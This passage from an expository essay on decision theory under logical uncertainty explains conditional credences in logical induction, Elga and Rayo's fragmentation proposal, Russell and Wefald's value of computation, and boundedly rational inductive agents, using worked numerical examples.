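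A trader can build a bet on A that is called off if φ is false. Suppose φ has credence 0.8 and "A and φ" has credence 0.6, so the credence in A given φ is 0.75. The trader buys a share of "A and φ" for 60 cents and sells three quarters of a share of φ, also for 60 cents. If φ is false, both are worthless and the trader breaks even. If φ is true, the trader gains 25 cents if A is true and loses 75 cents if A is false, just as if it had bought A for 75 cents. A trader that could exploit the conditional credences could therefore also exploit the ordinary credences, which the logical induction criterion rules out.

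If φ turns out to be false, the agent stops using the credences conditioned on φ, and its ordinary credences are unaffected. An agent that had added φ to its axioms would have to remove φ and redo whatever depended on it.

### Why standard decision theory gives calculation no value

In the worked decision, the agent could be unsure of a statement that a calculation would settle. Standard Bayesian decision theory doesn't allow this because it requires coherent credences, so the agent would already have credence 1 or 0 in the statement. With credence 1, acting is worth 10 and checking is worth 7. With credence 0, doing nothing is worth 0 and checking is worth −3. Checking is 3 worse than the best alternative in both cases, so an agent following the standard theory would never check.

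*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) illustrates the problem with an example. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson correctly answers a hard logic problem by noon, which is seconds away. Watson then learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. He should obviously look at it. But according to standard theory, he is already certain of the answer, so looking would take effort and gain him nothing.

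Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, proposed that economists should model boundedly rational agents as not knowing all the implications of what they know. The simplest way to do this is to drop the rules of coherence. Watson can then doubt the right answer, so the note is worth reading. But without any of these rules, he could also be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo show that requiring him to respect only *obvious* implications doesn't solve the problem, because chains of obvious steps again lead to logical omniscience.

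### Elga and Rayo's proposal

Elga and Rayo give the agent several sets of credences, each coherent and each available in a particular kind of situation. Suppose two people can both spell "dreamt", but only one of them thinks of it when a crossword clue asks for a word ending in MT. The other would spell it correctly if asked, but she can't access that information while looking at the clue. At each moment, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility according to the credences available to it then.

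In Elga and Rayo's theory, thinking makes more logical information available to an agent. They count facts about how words such as "and" work as facts about the world, so an agent with coherent credences can be unsure whether a complicated sentence is true. The agent only has to respect the obvious logical relations between the sentences it is attending to. When it attends to new sentences, it learns how they are related and conditions on what it has learned.

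For example, one of Moriarty's associates offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a long sentence about sun and wind is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see that at first. Suppose his credence in it is 0.2. Accepting the bet at once has an expected value of £15. If he could find out the answer first, he would expect to gain £95 with probability 0.2, which is worth £19, so it is rational for him to think first if the effort costs less than £4. He works through the sentence piece by piece. Its first half amounts to "it is sunny", and its second to "it is windy and not sunny". He sees that the two halves can't both be true, and declines the bet.

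The theory still requires an agent to do some calculations instantly. Elga and Rayo credit Sinan Dogramaci with an example about a card from a shuffled deck. If an agent attends to "it is an ace" and "it is a heart", and gives the first credence 4/52, the second 13/52 and their conjunction 1/52, it must immediately give "it is an ace or a heart" credence 16/52. We would usually allow a person a moment to work that out. Elga and Rayo accept that a realistic account of what is obvious to people would be messier.

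Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, finds theories of this kind promising but too crude. A poor chess player may know every fact needed to see that a move allows checkmate in two moves, but still miss it. People can often combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight, and Schwarz knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this. He thinks a better theory would describe how agents retrieve and combine stored information. That seems right as psychology, though an agent deciding whether to think mainly needs to estimate how likely thinking is to help and what resources it will use.

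### The value of a computation

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) reports that in 1971 I. J. Good distinguished perfect, "type I" rationality from "type II" rationality, which takes into account the resources that deliberation uses. One of his examples was a chess program, which can't examine every line of play and so has to choose which lines to follow and when to stop. Herbert Simon had suggested that an agent could stop when it found an option that was good enough, but the agent then needs some way to decide what counts as good enough.

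In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave an exact rule. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that they defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it runs that computation and continues optimally, minus the utility lost to all the computing involved. The agent runs the computation with the highest value, and acts when none has a positive value. In the worked decision, the check has a value of 1.5 at credence 0.95 and −2.1 at credence 0.99. Its value peaks at 6 when the credence is 0.9, where the agent would otherwise be undecided between acting and doing nothing. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same approach to decide how much a language model should reason before it answers.

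The words "continues optimally" matter because some computations are useful only when followed by others. Suppose the check has two halves that each lower the agent's utility by 1.5, and the first half reveals nothing by itself. An agent that considered only one step at a time would never start, because the first half alone can't change its decision. To get the value right, the agent has to consider what it might compute afterwards, which can itself take a lot of computing.

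*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) observes that reasoning perfectly about what to compute can be worse than not reasoning about it, because a good reasoner may reach the same solution with less computation by skipping that step. Horvitz (2021), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studies how to divide limited resources between planning how to solve a problem and solving it. Deciding how long to think also takes thought, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision, which threatens an infinite regress. Elga and Rayo admit that the agent must at some point simply choose. In practice it can often use a rule worked out in advance, such as the threshold of 29/30, which takes almost no computation to apply.

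Russell and Wefald's rule also needs credences about the results of calculations that the agent has not run. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that such time-limited estimates, which Good called "dynamic probabilities", can't obey the standard axioms of probability. An agent deciding whether to check a statement needs both its credence in the statement and an idea of how much computation the check would take. A logical inductor supplies credences that approach coherence over time, but ARCHES points out that the theory gives no effective estimate of the computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

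### Learning which beliefs to act on

An agent that uses a logical inductor's credences can still go wrong by choosing the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 each day, but believes that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, so it takes the $5. A trader that bets on this belief never loses money, because the bet is called off whenever the agent takes the $5. The agent can therefore go on taking the $5 forever without finding out that its belief is false. It could learn the truth by occasionally acting at random, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer don't want a theory of rationality to require that. Their paper, *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), credits Scott Garrabrant with pointing out this kind of problem.

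They judge an agent by how it learns over an endless series of decisions. In each round, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then sees the reward it actually gets. It never has to know what an option it didn't choose would have paid. The agent also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions:

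- On average, its estimates are not higher than its rewards in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the total reward in those tests must fall further and further below what the hypothesis promised.

The agent that always takes the $5 can't meet both conditions. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises $10 would promise more than the agent's estimate every day, and the agent would get $10 whenever it tested the hypothesis. The agent would have to raise its estimate to $10, and its estimates would then be too high unless it nearly always took the $10.

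The main guarantee generalises this argument. If in every round the agent can quickly identify an option and a minimum reward that the option is sure to pay, then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those minimums. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for options with unpredictable payoffs. If an option pays the value of a distant binary digit of pi, and no method as fast as the agent's can predict such digits, the agent learns to value the option at 1/2. It then turns the option down if it can get 0.6 for certain, whereas the only advice in standard theory is to calculate the digit.

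The second result also applies to the worked decision. On a scale where losing 90 counts as 0 and gaining 10 counts as 1, doing nothing gives 0.9. Suppose the agent faces this decision repeatedly with different statements, 95% of which are true, and can't predict which. Acting without checking gives 0.95 on average, and checking gives 0.965. The agent's long-run average must therefore be at least 0.965, which it can't achieve by acting without checking.

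A program can meet the two conditions by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but can't bid more money than it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that repeatedly promises more than it delivers runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives an allowance that shrinks over time but adds up to an unlimited total, so a rejected one can eventually bid again. The program needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

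The theory also handles decisions that depend on the agent's own choice. Suppose one option always pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 only if the agent's program chooses the first. No logically omniscient agent can always pick the best option here, because knowing its own choice would make it choose differently. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the first option almost every time.

All these guarantees apply only in the long run, and the agent tries to maximise only its immediate reward. It must also keep testing hypotheses that predict more reward than it expects. In the worked decision, a single test could lose the agent 90, and an agent that couldn't survive that loss would gain nothing from a good long-run average. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their theory doesn't determine what odds anyone should accept on Goldbach's conjecture, and that no theory could.
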